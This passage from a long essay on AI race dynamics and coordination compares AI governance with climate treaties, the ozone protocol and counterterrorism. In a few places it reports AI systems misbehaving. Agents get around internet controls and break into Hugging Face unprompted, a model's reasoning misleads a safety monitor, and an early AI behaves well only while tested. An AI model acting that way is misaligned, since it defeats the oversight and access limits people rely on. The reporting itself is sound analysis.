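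If the two states are equally advanced and technological uncertainty is moderate, the paper's formulas imply that both race when *C* is below about 0.76, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. Between 0.76 and 2.2, each pauses if it expects the other to pause, as in a stag hunt. Above 2.2, each pauses whatever the other does. So if a government thought losing control of AI would be as bad as victory would be good, it would pause if it trusted its rival to do the same. When one state is well ahead, there is also a range of *C* in which the leader pauses and the laggard keeps racing in the hope of overtaking it. All these cutoffs are lower when the winner's advantage is smaller.

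The paper refutes the claim that a moratorium must always be against a country's interests. But its "pause" is milder than the word suggests, because in this example a state that pauses while an equally advanced rival races still has a 32% chance of building superintelligence first. If it had no chance, the harm from a catastrophe, *C*, would cancel out as it does in Tan's model, and a state would not pause while its rival raced, whatever the value of *C*. It could still be willing to pause if its rival did, so the case for a mutual moratorium is stronger than the case for a unilateral one.

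### People playing an AI race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) studies how people behave under this kind of pressure. The 340 people who completed the experiment were recruited online and paired as rival technology companies. In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, for an expected length of nine rounds.

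The winner received 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. But anyone who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. For a player who was always unsafe, the chance of a setback was *p*, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. A player who was unsafe half the time faced half that risk.

Two players who are always safe earn 59 points each on average, and two who are always unsafe earn 68 × (1 − *p*), so both do better by being safe if *p* exceeds 13%. But an unsafe player earns 121.6 × (1 − *p*) against an opponent who is always safe. If players have to choose one course for the whole race, each is tempted to abandon safety until *p* reaches 51%. Between 51% and 92%, the game is a stag hunt, in which each player does best by matching the other's choice and both do better if they choose safety.

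After the first round, participants chose unsafe development 64% of the time when *p* was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. They chose it more often than not even in the riskiest group, where two players who always did so would earn an average of 6.8 points instead of 59. This may be partly because a player can beat an always-safe opponent by being unsafe just once, which carries little risk.

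Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed. Participants were no more careful at 90% than at 60%, and their taste for risk in a separate gambling task didn't predict their choices. In further analysis, the rival's previous move mattered most. If the rival had just been unsafe, the odds that a player would be unsafe next were nearly twice as high. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Being ahead made players more cautious only after rounds in which both players had been safe, and this effect was statistically significant in one version of the full analysis but not in another.

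The experiment is reasonable evidence that people respond to reckless rivals by becoming reckless themselves, and it fits models in which rivals respond to each other. It is much weaker evidence about extinction. In the experiment, a setback harmed only the player who suffered it, and players who lost the race were safe from setbacks, whereas a real catastrophe would harm the losers too.

### What the models leave out

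Two players are much easier to analyse than the dozen or more companies and governments that matter in practice. Tan argues that the shared danger would still cancel out with more players, and Roussel and colleagues expect more players to leave less room for a moratorium. Interests also differ within a country. A president may care more about the next election than about the next twenty years, and a government that wants to slow down may face companies that don't.

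These models also give the players the same estimate of the danger, except where Tan lets each developer trust its own system more than its rival's. Real developers don't share one estimate. Suppose one government in Roussel and colleagues' example puts *C* at 0.5 and the other puts it at 5. The first will race and the second will pause, even if each knows exactly what the other is doing. Inspectors can't resolve that disagreement by counting chips, so the governments would need to agree on evidence about the risk, or one would have to offer the other something in return for restraint.

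Real companies and governments can also change the incentives by making side payments, imposing sanctions, buying each other's products or passing laws. So the models are more useful for showing what an agreement would have to change than for predicting that one will fail.

### Could AI help people cooperate?

More capable AI might make agreements easier to reach and enforce. 80,000 Hours' *Using AI to enhance societal decision making* suggests that AI negotiators could simulate thousands of hours of talks and find deals that people would miss. AI inspectors could check whether a rival was training a forbidden model without revealing the rival's other secrets. The article cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that leaders often go to war because they can't share information or make reliable commitments, even when a peaceful settlement would leave both sides better off.

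Such tools would help most in a stag hunt, where the parties already want to cooperate. They could also shorten the delay that makes pacing fragile in Fudenberg and Koh's model. In a prisoner's dilemma, an AI inspector could detect cheating, but somebody would still have to punish it. Better information could be dangerous near the end of a race. Tan warns that a developer that sees its rival about to win may rush out an unsafe system, and so recommends combining verification with a promise to share the prize.

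The parties would also have to trust the inspector. China is unlikely to trust an American model, and the United States is unlikely to trust a Chinese one. Each could use its own, but the incidents of July 2026 showed that AI monitors can fail, since a misbehaving model's reasoning would have misled one of Anthropic's monitors. AI also doesn't automatically bring restraint to a race. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) found that AI models used more extreme strategies than people did in the game from the experiment.

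80,000 Hours acknowledges that the field is immature, with only a handful of projects, and that better planning and negotiation tools could help a group seize power or speed up the dangerous capabilities they are meant to control. Companies may build many of these tools anyway for profit, but perhaps only after AI has become too powerful for an agreement to matter. 80,000 Hours therefore argues for developing verification tools early, because a few months could determine whether safety commitments are in place before dangerous systems arrive.

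## What the record on climate change shows

Governments have tried to coordinate on climate change for almost forty years. Their results are some of the best evidence on the fourth premise of the optimistic argument, that humanity will govern AI well enough, but people draw opposite lessons from them.

Governments knew about the danger of climate change and failed to act. Shah (2026), in *Five Facts You Need To Know*, quotes Anne Olhoff, who helped write the latest United Nations report on emissions: "We've spent decades postponing cuts to emissions and now we're facing the consequences." Writing after an AI summit in Paris, Perlo (2025) recalls in *After Paris* that the climate commitments governments made in the same city in 2015 have failed to avert global warming, and he wants future AI summits to learn from that.

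The other lesson is that humanity acted late but still escaped the worst forecasts. Barak Gila, a former software engineer, is similarly hopeful about AI. In a forum post, he calls AI risk "real, but not existential", like climate change. He expects AI agents to ignore their makers' wishes, but thinks people can keep them off the internet during testing, require human approval for important decisions and, as a last resort, destroy them by military force. He advises people to stop worrying until 2030 if they think AI has less than a 5% chance of killing everyone by 2035. The first of his safeguards has already failed once, when OpenAI's agents got around their internet controls in July 2026, though the world easily survived, as he would expect.

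### Emissions and warming since 1990

In 1988 a conference in Toronto proposed that the world cut its carbon dioxide emissions by 20% by 2005. By 2004, emissions had instead risen by 32%, according to the economist Scott Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*.

Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) gives the main figures from the UN Environment Programme's (UNEP) latest Emissions Gap Report, published in October 2026. Greenhouse gas emissions grew by 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2015 and have grown by 0.8% a year since 2016. In 2025 they equalled 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, at least one and a half times the 1990 level. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes while 124 others added 7.2 billion, according to the UNEP summary in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026).

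Projected warming has nevertheless fallen. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, projections for this century were 3 to 3.5°C, according to *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections* (2025) by IIASA, a research institute whose staff contribute to UNEP's reports. The newspaper Dawn puts the earlier figure at around 4°C. The table shows UNEP's projections since then, with the 2026 figures from IIASA's *New UN report lays out emissions cuts needed for return to 1.5°C* (2026).

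| UNEP report | Warming this century under current policies | Warming if countries also keep their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.1°C | 2.6 to 2.8°C |
| 2025 | 2.8°C | 2.3 to 2.5°C |
| 2026 | 2.8°C | 2.6°C |

Expected warming has therefore fallen by 0.2 to 1.2°C since 2015, depending on the starting figure, but the last column got worse in 2026. IIASA attributes this to changes in who takes part in the Paris Agreement, which the United States left in January, and to new estimates of past emissions. Countries agreed in Paris to keep warming well below 2°C and to aim for 1.5°C. UNEP now considers passing 1.5°C unavoidable. In the best path it still thinks possible, warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C, which requires countries to cut emissions by 45% by 2035, while their pledges would cut them by 11% to 15%.

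The latest UN climate summit, COP31, ended in Antalya, Turkey, on 22 November 2026 without an overall agreement. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the European Union, Britain and several vulnerable countries rejected a proposed pact that made no clear reference to curbing fossil fuels. A small group had blocked such a reference, according to European Parliament Research's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026). Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the EU instead, and say that many developing countries would have accepted the text despite its flaws. The talks work by consensus, so a few countries can stop the rest. Outside the negotiations, about 80 countries adopted a target of getting 35% of the energy they use from electricity by 2035.

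### Treaties and cheap solar power

UNEP credits both climate policy and technology for the improvement but doesn't say how much each contributed. The evidence for technology is strong. Renewable electricity capacity has grown three times faster since the Paris Agreement than forecasters anticipated, and it is the only area of climate action that UNEP finds on track for 2030. Solar power and lithium-ion batteries each cost about 90% less than in 2010, and cheap batteries let people use solar power after dark. A country that builds a solar farm because it is the cheapest source of electricity benefits even if no other country does the same, so it isn't tempted to free-ride.

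The pledges seem to have done less. IIASA reports that the newest ones made a negligible difference to expected warming, and the table implies that keeping every pledge would lower it by only 0.2°C.

Before the Paris summit, Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested the idea behind the agreement in a game, which Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes. Players could avert a catastrophe by putting enough poker chips into a shared pot, but they knew only roughly how many were needed. They agreed on a common goal, and each pledged a contribution. Players who could review one another's pledges, as countries do under the Paris Agreement, set a higher goal and pledged more than players who couldn't, but they contributed barely more. This result is a reason for caution about copying the agreement for AI, which Harvard International Review's *Envisioning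 an AI Paris Agreement* proposes.

Paris may still have had indirect effects that a short game can't capture. Bill Hare, who runs the think tank Climate Analytics, says it "helped steer countries' policies and public expectations" (Inside Climate News' *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action*). Governments deserve much of the credit for cheap solar power, but they earned it mainly through national policy rather than by keeping promises to one another. Germany paid generous prices for solar power in the 2000s, when it was still expensive, and China supported the factories that later made panels for the world.

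AI developers can't count on technological progress to reduce risk in the same way. Better energy technology makes cutting emissions cheaper, but better AI technology can increase the danger and let more developers create it. The closest equivalent to cheap solar power would be a safety technique that also made AI cheaper or more useful, so that even careless companies would want it.

### Why the ozone treaty worked and Kyoto did not

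The Montreal Protocol of 1987 shows how much a treaty can achieve. It phased out CFCs, refrigerator and air-conditioner chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. Jehn (2026) notes that 197 countries have joined and that the protocol cut the substances it covers by almost 100%. CFCs also warm the planet, and *Tackling the climate crisis using lessons from the Montreal Protocol* estimates that the treaty prevented about 2.5°C of extra warming.

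The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 called for rich countries to cut their greenhouse gas emissions to an average of about 5% below 1990 levels by 2008–2012. Barrett argues that a climate treaty has to attract most countries, make them comply and require large cuts, and that Kyoto did none of these. The United States never ratified it. China and India joined, but the treaty didn't require them to cut anything. Canada promised to cut its emissions to 6% below the 1990 level, but in 2005 its emissions were 30% above that target.

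Kyoto's penalty for missing a target was almost useless. A country that emitted 100 tonnes too much had to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But the country also had to agree to its own target for that period, so it could insist on a looser one that cancelled the penalty. Barrett contrasts this with a trade dispute in which the European Union threatened tariffs on American goods after the United States broke world trade rules with its steel tariffs. President George W. Bush dropped the steel tariffs before the European ones began. The threat worked because the European Union, rather than the United States, would decide whether to carry it out.

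The Montreal Protocol's negotiators used a similar threat. Members could not trade CFCs, or products containing them, with countries outside the treaty, so staying out became more expensive as more countries joined. A hypothetical country that would save $100 million by staying out, but lose $5 million of trade with each member, would be better off outside only if the treaty had fewer than 20 members. In game theory terms, the trade ban turned a prisoner's dilemma into something closer to a stag hunt.

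Rich countries also compensated poorer ones for giving up CFCs. *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* (Barrett, 2009) reports that they had contributed over $2.5 billion. India had planned to expand its use of CFCs, but joined the Montreal Protocol in 1992 as its export market shrank and the treaty offered it money. By contrast, when India announced in 2015 that it would double coal production, Barrett says the rest of the world "just pretty much shrugged its shoulders".

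Montreal's negotiators also had an easier problem. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and Barrett notes that they were also best placed to make the replacements. DuPont, the largest American producer, no longer earned much from CFCs because its patents had expired. Ozone loss harmed every country, mainly through skin cancer, and substitutes were cheap compared with that harm. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein attributes part of the difference between the treaties to American self-interest. President Reagan supported Montreal, whereas Bush thought Kyoto would seriously harm the American economy.

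Some scholars think these circumstances explain nearly everything. The political scientist Jessica Green argues that the main obstacle to climate action is the political power of fossil fuel companies, and that free riding matters less. Her argument helps explain why Kyoto was so weak, but the chemical industry also fought the Montreal Protocol. Stephen Andersen, who worked on ozone for the US government, recalls that companies thought they had blocked the treaty, and that they disclosed almost no alternatives to CFCs until governments signed it. After the signing, the companies discovered they had more alternatives than they expected. The substitutes therefore became cheap and plentiful partly because the treaty created a market for them.

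Barrett doubts that Montreal's trade ban could be extended to the whole economy, because customs officers would have to work out how much carbon went into every product. He recommends separate agreements for particular gases and industries, such as the 2016 Kigali Amendment on HFCs, greenhouse gases that had replaced CFCs.

### How AI compares

| | Ozone | Climate | AI | Is AI easier than climate? |
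|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Number of actors** | A few producers | Nearly every country and company | A few frontier companies, mostly American and Chinese | Easier for now |
| **Who gains from the dangerous activity** | Producers, who could also sell substitutes | Fuel producers and energy users | Developers, their customers and states that want an advantage | Easier for safety rules, not for a halt |
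| **Visibility of harm** | Scientists can measure ozone loss | Scientists can measure warming | People can see incidents, but not a model's aims | Harder |
| **Speed** | Decades | Decades | Months or years | Harder |
| **Chance to correct mistakes** | The ozone layer can recover | Partial, slow and costly | Good after small failures, perhaps none after a takeover | Harder in the worst case |
| **Cost of restraint** | Modest | High but falling | Low for some safeguards, very high for a long halt | Depends on the restraint |
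| **Ease of verification** | Inspectors can check production and trade | Inspectors can estimate emissions from fuel use | Inspectors can find big data centres, but can't easily tell what they compute | Probably harder |

AI's main advantage over climate change as a coordination problem is that only a few companies build frontier models. Two governments could regulate most of them, while the COP31 negotiators needed nearly two hundred countries to agree. A coalition could also copy the Montreal Protocol's trade ban by refusing to sell advanced chips to countries that rejected its safety rules, since only a few companies can make those chips. This advantage may not last, because better chips and methods make it cheaper every year to build a model with a given level of ability.

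AI companies also resemble DuPont more than they resemble coal companies. If a rule required safer models, the companies that build today's models could probably build the safer ones too, and the rule would also hold back their competitors. A coal company has no such advantage in making solar panels. But AI companies would no longer resemble DuPont if the rule banned building more capable models, because they would then have no new product to sell.

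AI's greatest disadvantage compared with climate change is how fast it is advancing. Barrett judges that the Montreal Protocol had done its main work 11 years after governments negotiated it, while the Kyoto Protocol took 11 years to start its first period of emission limits. The best AI score on the Remote Labor Index rose about 16-fold in 13 months. Even a treaty as quick as the Montreal Protocol could take effect only after superintelligence has been developed.

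A ban on an AI model would also be harder to verify than a ban on a gas. In 2018, scientists monitoring the air found that emissions of a banned CFC were rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Air samples can't reveal a forbidden AI model, and a thief can copy one onto a few hard drives.

### When acting late is good enough

Late action works fairly well on climate change because most of the harm builds up slowly. UNEP estimates that every five years of emissions at the current level adds about 0.1°C to peak warming. A country that starts ten years late has helped cause real damage, but its cuts still prevent further warming.

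Delay is much more dangerous when a disaster would be sudden and final. If a technology had a 2% chance each year of killing everyone, a ten-year delay would carry an 18% chance of extinction. Otherwise, people would end the decade without having suffered any harm that might have persuaded them to act.

Climate change can also be abrupt. UNEP warns of irreversible changes to ice sheets, permafrost and ocean currents, and nobody knows exactly how much warming would cause them. Players in Barrett and Dannenberg's game faced the same kind of hidden threshold and still contributed too little. If they had known the exact number of chips required, each might have seen that one missing chip could ruin everyone. Nobody knows how capable an AI system would have to be to escape human control, so fear of a sudden disaster may not make developers hold back.

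AI may also do harm gradually, with plenty of warning. The blogger Scott Alexander mocked people who dismiss future dangers from AI because it already causes smaller problems. He compared them to someone who says climate change can't cause famine in 2100 because it is causing wildfires today. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI*, a reader objects that future climate change is the same process as today's, only further along, whereas narrow AI need not lead to superintelligence. Alexander replies that learning systems are steadily becoming more general. Progress since then favours his view, because one model can now do paid work in many fields.

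Alexander also describes an early AI that recognised when it was being tested, behaved well during the test and misbehaved again afterwards. He would rather study such problems in weak systems than first encounter them in dangerous ones. The attacks of July 2026 were similar but larger warnings, and AI companies learned from them. If the most dangerous failures all appear first in a milder form, developers may correct them in time.

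The record on climate change suggests that clear warnings are not enough. Scientists have measured rising carbon dioxide since the late 1950s, and emissions are still near their peak. Governments might respond faster to a frightening AI accident than to a slow rise in temperature, but they would have much less time.

Gradual harm from AI could also become harder to reverse as the harm grows. Governments can still build solar farms in a warmer climate, but gradual disempowerment could leave people unable to take decisions back from AI. The hopeful lesson from climate change therefore applies best to harms that leave people able to respond, such as job losses or limited misuse.

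## What the record on terrorism shows

People may have time to respond to limited misuse of AI, but a terrorist with a powerful enough weapon could kill millions before anyone reacted. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, defines misuse as a user deliberately causing harm with an AI system against its developer's intent. Governments have spent decades trying to keep terrorists from misusing other technologies. Some terrorists have long wanted to kill as many people as possible, yet attacks with chemical or biological weapons have been rare and have killed few people, and no terrorist has set off a nuclear weapon. Optimists take this record as a sign that governments may be able to contain the misuse of AI too. Pessimists answer that the terrorists who wanted to commit mass murder lacked the skill, and that AI could supply it.

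### Deaths from terrorism

According to the Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Terrorism Index 2026*, terrorists killed 5,582 people in 2025, the fewest in any year since its data began in 2007 and about half the peak of 10,882 in 2015. Road accidents kill roughly 200 times as many people each year. Just under 70% of the terrorism deaths occurred in five countries: Pakistan, Burkina Faso, Nigeria, Niger and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Only 1% occurred outside countries affected by conflict.

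Counterterrorism doesn't explain all of the decline. Deaths from terrorism in Afghanistan have fallen by 95% since 2007, partly because the Taliban, who used to carry out many of the attacks, became the government. The Institute for Economics & Peace also thinks jihadists in the Sahel, south of the Sahara, are attacking fewer civilians to win support in territory they recently gained. It expects terrorism to rise again.

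The average attack in 2025 killed fewer than two people, but the deadliest killed 120. The deadliest attack killed 237 people in 2024 and more than 1,100 in 2023. The psychologist Steven Pinker, an optimist about human progress, accepts that attacks roughly follow a power law, in which they become rarer by about the same factor each time the death toll rises tenfold. Six attacks in 2024 and 2025 each killed more than 100 people, or three a year. If attacks became ten times rarer with each tenfold rise, one that killed more than a million people would happen about once in 3,300 years.

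That number isn't very reliable. *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"* quotes Pinker's warning that the largest attacks scatter around the curve or fall below it, so the pattern can't show how likely the worst case is. The calculation also assumes that terrorists' weapons stay much the same.

### Aum Shinrikyo and the anthrax letters

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult whose leader predicted the end of the world, had thousands of followers, a lot of money and trained scientists. Its attempts at biological attacks killed nobody. In 1995 its members released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway, apparently to disrupt a police investigation. The attack killed 13 people and injured thousands, a terrible toll but a small one given the cult's resources and ambitions.

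In 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and politicians. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at a US Army laboratory, had acted alone, perhaps to revive support for a vaccine programme he worked on. He died before prosecutors could charge him, and a National Academy of Sciences panel later found that the scientific evidence alone did not prove the FBI's case.

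If the FBI was right, Ivins had expert skill but did not want to kill on a huge scale. Aum's leaders did want to, but they weren't skilled enough. Amodei argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* that people have been protected so far because the skill and the wish rarely occur in the same person, since someone with the discipline to become an expert usually has a career and a future to lose. He fears that AI could give an expert's ability to someone who has no career or future to lose.

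*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) also uses Aum as its example, and argues that a similar group could do far more damage with AI's help. But Aum already had scientists, and poor organisation and practical mistakes may have contributed as much to its failures as missing knowledge did. AI might help less with organisation and practical work, at least until it can direct people or robots through a whole project.

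Records of ordinary attacks give some support to the pessimists. The Institute for Economics & Peace reports that lone attackers carried out 93% of fatal terrorist attacks in Western countries over the past five years and were three times as likely to succeed as groups of two or more. A group can share difficult work, but every extra member might talk, make a mistake or attract the police. AI could give a lone attacker some of a group's expertise without adding members.

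### How the number of capable people matters

Suppose each of *n* people or groups able to cause a catastrophe has a probability *p* of attempting it and succeeding in any one year. If they act independently, the chance of at least one catastrophe in *t* years is

1 − (1 − *p*)^(*n* × *t*).

In the table, *p* is 1 in 10,000 and the period is ten years. The last column is for the case where safeguards stop 99% of the attempts that would otherwise succeed.

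| Capable actors | Chance of a catastrophe | Chance with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.99% | 9.5% |

The world would probably get through the decade unharmed with ten capable actors, but a catastrophe would be almost certain with 10,000, even though no individual would be more dangerous. Excellent safeguards would reduce the risk from 10,000 actors only to that of 100 actors without safeguards.

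The example assumes that newcomers are as likely to attack as the people who were already capable. They might be less likely, because most people who gain access to a powerful model want help with their work, or more likely, if AI removes the years of training that deter unstable people.

The absence of any such catastrophe so far is therefore more reassuring if many people could have caused one. If 10,000 people had been able to for ten years and none had, each person's yearly chance of causing one was probably below about 1 in 33,000, since a higher rate would have left less than a 5% chance of no catastrophe. That would mean hardly anybody wants a catastrophe, and spreading the ability to more people would add less danger. If only ten people had been able to, the same record would be compatible with a yearly chance of up to 3% each, which is little reassurance. Optimists and pessimists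 can thus agree on the history of terrorism and disagree about AI because they make different guesses about how many people were ever capable of causing a catastrophe.

### The bet between Rees and Pinker

The astronomer Martin Rees made such a guess on the website Long Bets, where he wrote that by 2020 thousands or even millions of people would be able to cause a biological catastrophe. He bet that "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties within six months, in an event starting by the end of 2020. Pinker took the other side in 2017, with $400 for charity at stake.

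The two men set out their reasons in a joint article, *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees, 2021). Pinker thought that few people want senseless destruction, that even fewer have the knowledge and discipline to engineer a dangerous germ, and that complex plots tend to collapse through accidents, incompetence, betrayal or surveillance. Rees replied that one success would be too many if the damage spread worldwide. He worried most about a deranged loner, since terrorists with a political aim have reason to avoid a weapon that might kill their own supporters. He also doubted that governments could enforce rules on biology everywhere, because biologists, unlike the builders of nuclear weapons, work with small, ordinary equipment.

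COVID-19 caused far more than a million casualties, but the bet excluded natural pandemics. Rees would win if the virus had escaped from a laboratory. In January 2021 most experts thought it had jumped from animals to people, but Rees and Pinker agreed that the evidence wasn't good enough to settle it. The science writer Matt Ridley reports that they agreed in 2022 that Rees would win if two of 11 named public health agencies said by the end of 2024 that a laboratory leak was more likely than not. They adopted the Metaculus forecasting question *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim*, where the typical forecaster gave this a 2% chance.

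Pinker won on that test, but it measured what agencies were willing to say, and Ridley argues that most of them did not want to say anything. Rees had come to think a leak more likely than not, and Pinker himself put the chance of one at 60%. Pinker accepted in a letter to *The Spectator*, *Betting men* (Pinker, 2024), that winning did not resolve the scientific question.

The result is weak evidence about terrorism either way. A leak would have been an accident, and would have shown that well-meaning researchers can be more dangerous than terrorists. Rees's fears could still have been justified if the origin was natural, because even a 5% yearly risk of a man-made disaster would leave an 81% chance of avoiding one for four years. The dispute shows how hard it can be to identify the cause of a biological disaster, and therefore to punish whoever was responsible.

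### Does AI help attackers or defenders more?

*Superintelligence Strategy* reports that some leading models without safeguards outscored experts on many virology tests in early 2025. That May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training make weapons. Neither fact shows that a novice could carry out an attack, since answering questions is easier than doing the work, but it would be very bad to wait for a real attack to find out.

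Evidence from computer security is more direct. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to do most of the work in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations. The attackers got into a few of them, though some of the findings Claude reported were false. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone directing them, so a similar model without safeguards would give a criminal a powerful tool.

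Defenders can use the same abilities to find and repair weaknesses first. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* calls the balance between attack and defence "somewhat unclear" where attackers try to avoid detection, because AI may also help to catch them. It warns that institutions need time to adapt to new kinds of misuse, so even a technology that eventually favours defenders could help attackers at first. Defenders probably have better prospects in software than in biology, because a company can send a repair to millions of computers within days, whereas a new vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and given to patients.

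### Misuse as the main danger

The philosopher Michael Huemer argues that the main danger from AI is human misuse, rather than systems that turn on people of their own accord. Nielsen takes a similar view in *ASI existential risk*. He thinks the fundamental danger is the power that superintelligence would confer, which would make it easy for people to create dangerous technologies. He adds that many people find a rogue AI implausible and wrongly conclude that there is no existential risk.

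This argument has the advantage of starting from a known motive. Some people have wanted to commit mass murder, while the evidence that AI systems seek power for their own purposes is still weak. An obedient AI would also help a murderer as readily as it would help a tyrant, unless its developer had trained it to refuse.

The argument is stronger for large disasters than for human extinction. Most terrorists want a state, a revolution or revenge on a particular enemy, and none of those aims requires everyone to die. A rogue superintelligence might have no such reason to leave survivors. Misuse could therefore be more likely than loss of control to kill millions of people, even if it is less likely to cause extinction. The two dangers also overlap, because someone might deliberately release a system that nobody could control.

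### What governments did together

Governments have cooperated against terrorism more readily than against climate change. In 2006 British, American and Pakistani agencies worked together to stop a plot to blow up airliners over the Atlantic. International aviation rules have required reinforced cockpit doors on large passenger aircraft since 2003, and a country can refuse flights from airports it considers unsafe, so other governments have a reason to meet the standards. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires every state to make it illegal for terrorists to acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to control the materials needed to make them. Governments have carried out the resolution unevenly, and the committee that oversees it can't punish those that fall short.

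A government gains from stopping an attack on its own people even if other governments do little, whereas most of the benefit of cutting its emissions goes to other countries. Terrorists also have far less political influence than fuel companies and motorists, and sharing a warning about a plot costs much less than replacing a power station.

Cooperation fails when governments disagree about who the enemy is. Some use armed groups as proxies against their neighbours. More than 41% of terrorist attacks occur within 50 kilometres of an international border, according to the Institute for Economics & Peace, partly because attackers can cross into places where the soldiers chasing them can't follow. Militants crossing between Afghanistan and Pakistan were the main cause of the open conflict that broke out between the two countries in February 2026.

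The United States and China have a common interest in keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists. They could share warnings, screen users and protect models from theft without giving up much in their competition with each other. Agreeing to slow their own companies would be harder, because each country wants its own industry to lead. Even a narrow agreement on misuse could fail if one developer released a dangerous model for anyone to download, since nobody could recall the copies.

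### The cost of overreaction

Governments can also do too much. The political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart found that the United States spent over $1 trillion more on domestic security in the decade after the attacks of 11 September 2001 than it would have at earlier rates. The extra spending would have been justified only if it had prevented more than four attacks a day of the size attempted in Times Square in 2010. They also found that reinforced cockpit doors cost about $800,000 for each life saved, well below the $10 million at which a life is usually valued, while air marshals cost about $180 million.

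The fear that follows an attack can also do harm. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that about 1,600 more Americans died on the roads in the year after the 2001 attacks because people drove instead of flying. Fear after an AI attack could similarly lead governments to restrict useful medical research or introduce permanent mass surveillance.

But a disaster that people prevented can look like a false alarm. Pinker cites the Y2K bug as an example of exaggerated fear, because the world spent about $100 billion preparing computers for the year 2000 and little went wrong. *A Detailed Critique* replies that some of the danger was real, and that the preparations helped financial markets reopen quickly after the 2001 attacks. The evidence better supports Pinker's view that the spending was excessive, since many countries and small businesses did little to prepare and also had few problems.

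Mueller and Stewart's finding also depends on the size of the attacks that the spending prevents. At $10 million a life, an attack that killed a million people would cost $10 trillion. Spending $75 billion a year to prevent such an attack would be worthwhile if it lowered the yearly chance of one by at least 0.75 percentage points. Spending is easier to justify on measures that are useful even if no terrorist attacks. Detecting new diseases early, for example, would also save lives in a natural pandemic.

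## How well companies and governments have coordinated on AI so far

The fourth premise of the optimistic argument is that humanity will govern AI well enough. People have been trying to coordinate on AI for almost four years, and their record is more direct evidence on this premise than the responses to climate change and terrorism. The table shows whom the main efforts bind, who can check compliance, and what changed as a result.

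| Act | Who is bound | Who checks | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter asking for a six-month pause (2023) | Nobody | Nobody | No leading company paused |
| Companies' promises at the Seoul summit (2024) | 16 companies, voluntarily | Mostly the companies | Several published safety policies |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Developers of the largest models | State officials, who can seek fines | Developers must publish safety plans and report some incidents |
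| Anthropic's embedded evaluators (September 2026) | Anthropic, voluntarily | The evaluators | Outsiders work inside the company |
| US–China incident channel (September 2026) | Two governments, loosely | Nobody | Each agreed to a way of warning the other |
| OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra (September 2026) | OpenAI, voluntarily | Nobody outside OpenAI | A later model came out instead |
| White House accord (September 2026) | Six companies, but not legally | Outside auditors, if companies hire them | Companies agreed on a list of controls |
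| Anthropic's training delay (November 2026) | Anthropic, voluntarily | Perhaps the evaluators | Its next big training run starts at least six weeks late |

### From the pause letter to the first laws

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* asked all AI companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Elon Musk signed it and launched his own AI company, xAI, the same year. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then, because the models were too weak to act coherently on their own or seriously deceive people, so researchers would have learned little about alignment from studying them.

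Governments began holding AI summits in November 2023, when 28 countries, including the United States and China, declared at Bletchley Park in England that the most capable AI could cause catastrophic harm. In Seoul six months later, 16 companies promised not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below limits they chose themselves. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement.

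Laws have gone further than the summits. Amodei says Anthropic supported California's SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois. These laws mainly require transparency, so a company could publish a weak safety plan, follow it and stay within the law. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and they can be fined if they don't.

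By June 2026 Amodei thought transparency was no longer enough. He proposed regulating frontier models like aircraft, with compulsory tests by qualified outsiders for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. He was still asking for such a law in November. He had earlier favoured weaker rules because nobody knew what form the dangers would take, and a badly aimed law could have added paperwork while missing the worst of them.

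### Amodei's three-step plan

In July 2026, employees of frontier companies issued a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. Employees can put pressure on their managers or resign, but can't commit a company to anything. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon quit in September and accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives. A few days later, Amodei published his own call to pace the frontier.

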